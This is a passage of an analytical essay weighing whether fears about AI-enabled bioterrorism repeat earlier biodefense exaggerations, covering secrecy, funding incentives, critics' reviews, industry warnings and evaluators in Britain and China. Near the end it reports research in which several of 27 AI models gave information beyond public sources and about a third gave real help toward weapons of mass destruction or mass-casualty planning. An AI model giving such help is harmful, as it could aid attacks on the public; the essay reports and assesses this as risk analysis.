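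AI developers also keep their most sensitive tests private, for safety and to keep future scores meaningful. Outsiders have little assurance that anyone independent is checking. In the review by Stelling and colleagues, seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit, and the median company scored zero for having a senior executive in charge of risk. The review covers companies' written commitments, so some may do more than they say.

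Secrecy can protect a bias that came from somewhere else, but it doesn't itself push assessments in a particular direction. It hid a real weapons program in the Soviet Union, and in 2003 it hid the weakness of the evidence against Iraq.

### Experts who depend on the threat

Leitenberg described an "edifice of institutes, programs, conferences, and publicists" that kept the exaggeration going. The incentive he had in mind still exists, because an institute that studies catastrophic attacks will struggle to raise money if people stop fearing such attacks.

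But the people with this incentive have often played down the threat. The Army's own college published Leitenberg. Jenkins worked at RAND, which relied largely on government contracts, and the State Department sponsored the skeptical article by Lentzos and colleagues. Gryphon, the contractor with the most to gain from a market in AI biorisk testing, provides the most direct test of the suspicion. It took part in three early studies that compared chatbots with the internet. RAND's and OpenAI's found no significant effect, and Anthropic's reported only "minor uplift".

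Any pressure toward alarm therefore probably affects what these experts study more than what they find. Funding is also an incentive rather than an assumption, so at most it can explain why people have kept an assumption.

### How well have the recent critics aged?

Gryphon's record comes from *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2025), the most thorough academic criticism of the early tests. In it, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the public evidence for the fears that chatbots would help people plan an attack and that specialized biological models would help them design a pathogen. They found the studies immature, often speculative and not always transparent in their methods. They knew of no study that had tested how better access to information affects the later steps of an attack. They concluded that the harm was a future risk rather than an immediate threat.

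A 2023 online essay had already examined the evidence cited in papers about bioterrorism and open AI models, which anyone can download and modify. This check was worthwhile because weak evidence could spread widely. The MIT classroom exercise did not include a comparison with people using only the internet, yet a news report about it in *Science* helped bring the subject to policymakers' attention within months.

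In the discussion that followed the essay, one critic also objected to the design of RAND's planning exercise, which was still under way. The rules barred all teams from using printed books, so a chatbot trained on textbooks could give its users information that the internet-only teams might lack. That flaw should have made the chatbots look more useful, which if anything makes RAND's finding of no measurable benefit slightly more convincing.

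Peppin and colleagues based their judgment of the danger on models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. Since then, novices with AI have done much better on computer-based biology problems, and researchers have completed the large laboratory trial in Cambridge. Their criticism of the methods has held up better than their judgment of the danger. The trial studied later steps, as they had asked, but still couldn't measure the effect precisely.

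The critics have interests too. Four of the academic review's 13 authors worked at Cohere or Mistral, companies that would bear some of the cost of stricter rules. Cohere scored 8 percent, the lowest of the 12 companies SaferAI graded. Such interests don't refute the review or the results from Gryphon, which has an interest in selling tests.

The review by Peppin and colleagues also found little cross-citation between AI safety papers and the existing literature on managing biological risks. Some AI researchers may have adopted the old fears without the methods biosafety specialists use to trace a danger through every stage, in which case part of the problem is that they inherited too little.

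Biosecurity specialists disagree about whether the field is repeating its mistakes and which technologies to worry about. One told 80,000 Hours that they had heard for 20 years that each new technology would let anyone become a bioterrorist, and thought the talk about AI was "a little too alarmist". Another called the worry about chatbots "hyperbolic sci-fi" but feared specialized tools that could design sequences able to evade DNA screening.

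### Should warnings from industry count for more?

Bergen accepts that after 2001 officials exaggerated the threat of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, but he trusts today's alarm because "AI industry leaders, not politicians" are raising it. He cites a June 2026 warning by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that some AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures.

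The contrast between the two periods is less clear than he suggests. Scientists led much of the earlier alarm. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate like Hassabis, advised Clinton, and the microbiologists' society lobbied for the funding. Politicians have also raised the alarm this time. Lentzos and colleagues recall that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned before his 2023 AI safety summit that AI could make it easier to build biological weapons.

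Industry leaders also have commercial reasons to warn of the danger even if it is small, such as gaining publicity and prompting rules that burden their rivals. But a warning hurts their business too, since it invites regulation, lawsuits and demands for expensive safeguards.

A warning is strong evidence of danger only if the speaker would probably have stayed quiet had the danger been small. Suppose leaders would warn the public 90 percent of the time if the danger were serious and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Their warning should then triple a listener's odds that the danger is serious. If they would warn 80 percent of the time even when it wasn't serious, the odds should rise by only an eighth. Nobody knows the real percentages, but the leaders' commercial interests bring them closer together. This weakens Bergen's inference, though the warning is still some evidence of danger.

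It is better to judge the claim itself than the person making it. SecureBio's virology test shows that Altman and Hassabis were right about the exams, and people can check this without trusting either man. Inferring the risk of an attack from exam results requires evidence about skill, organization and intent, which the earlier experts also lacked. Bergen's report about Boko Haram is more useful here than an executive's warning because it shows what an actual terrorist group did.

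### Biology on other countries' lists

British and Chinese AI evaluators also test for biological risk, which suggests that American biodefense is not the only reason evaluators worry about biology. The UK AI Security Institute has included biological misuse in its work since it began in 2023. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven kinds of risk, one of which is biological and chemical.

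For persuasion and manipulation, the Shanghai researchers placed most models in their "yellow zone", which calls for stronger safeguards. They didn't rank biology as high. For biology and chemistry, they said only that they couldn't rule out the yellow zone for most models, and that any stronger claim would need detailed threat modeling. No model reached the red zone for any of the risks.

Evaluators in all three countries could have reached the same worry for good reasons of their own. Epidemics cross borders, and chatbots everywhere are trained on much the same published biology. China also experienced Japanese biological attacks during the Second World War and the SARS epidemic of 2003. Britain ran its own weapons program after that war, though Wright notes that the government's chief scientific adviser in the 1960s reportedly considered the bacteriological work to be of "no military value".

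But work in the three countries was connected. The Shanghai researchers used Inspect, the British institute's testing software, and cite Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and METR when describing the kinds of risk that concern them. They developed their framework with Concordia AI, which now works with the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Sunak's 2023 summit brought together politicians and technology leaders from several countries.

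To tell whether one old manuscript was copied from another, scholars look for shared mistakes, because two scribes can both be right independently. The same approach would help here. Three countries might each decide on their own to test models for biological risk, so an arbitrary pass mark or an odd category that appeared in all three would be better evidence of copying. The evidence so far is mixed. Shanghai AI Lab, like OpenAI, tests whether models can find errors in laboratory procedures, but it leaves nuclear and radiological weapons out of its seven areas and adds collusion between AI agents. Its method also requires evaluators to name a "threat source", so in principle it includes the actor whom Jenkins accused his colleagues of neglecting.

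The comparison makes it unlikely that biology is on these lists only because of American biodefense. But the evaluators have read each other's work, so the comparison doesn't provide three independent pieces of evidence for the danger.

### When old habits hide a danger

Some habits from biodefense could also lead evaluators to underestimate the risk, such as working from a fixed list of dangers. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their policies concentrate on predefined categories such as CBRN and hacking. One specialist in the 80,000 Hours interviews feared that a young field could become "prematurely anchored" to certain ideas or miss some risks.

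Skepticism can also be an old habit, since a specialist who has seen years of inflated warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be inflated. Another interviewee thought the world had been lucky, because an expert judging AI a few years earlier might have concluded that it had no chance of doing anything dangerous with biology. Most specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey similarly expected AI to take longer to match top virologists than it did. The old belief that a lack of hands-on skill would stop most attackers could mislead people in the same way if AI turns out to teach more of that skill than they expect.

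Caution about dangerous information can also make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators replace hazardous tasks with harmless ones and often keep the most sensitive questions from outside testers. These precautions are sensible, but a model may be more useful for the real task than for the substitute. Testing only the best-known models could also miss a danger. Bergen reports that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism put questions about weapons of mass destruction to 27 AI models in research published in July 2026. Fifteen gave information beyond what was publicly available, and about a third gave what the researchers considered real help with making such a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. A good result for one company's model is little evidence that the others are safe, and an attacker can choose whichever model is most willing to help.
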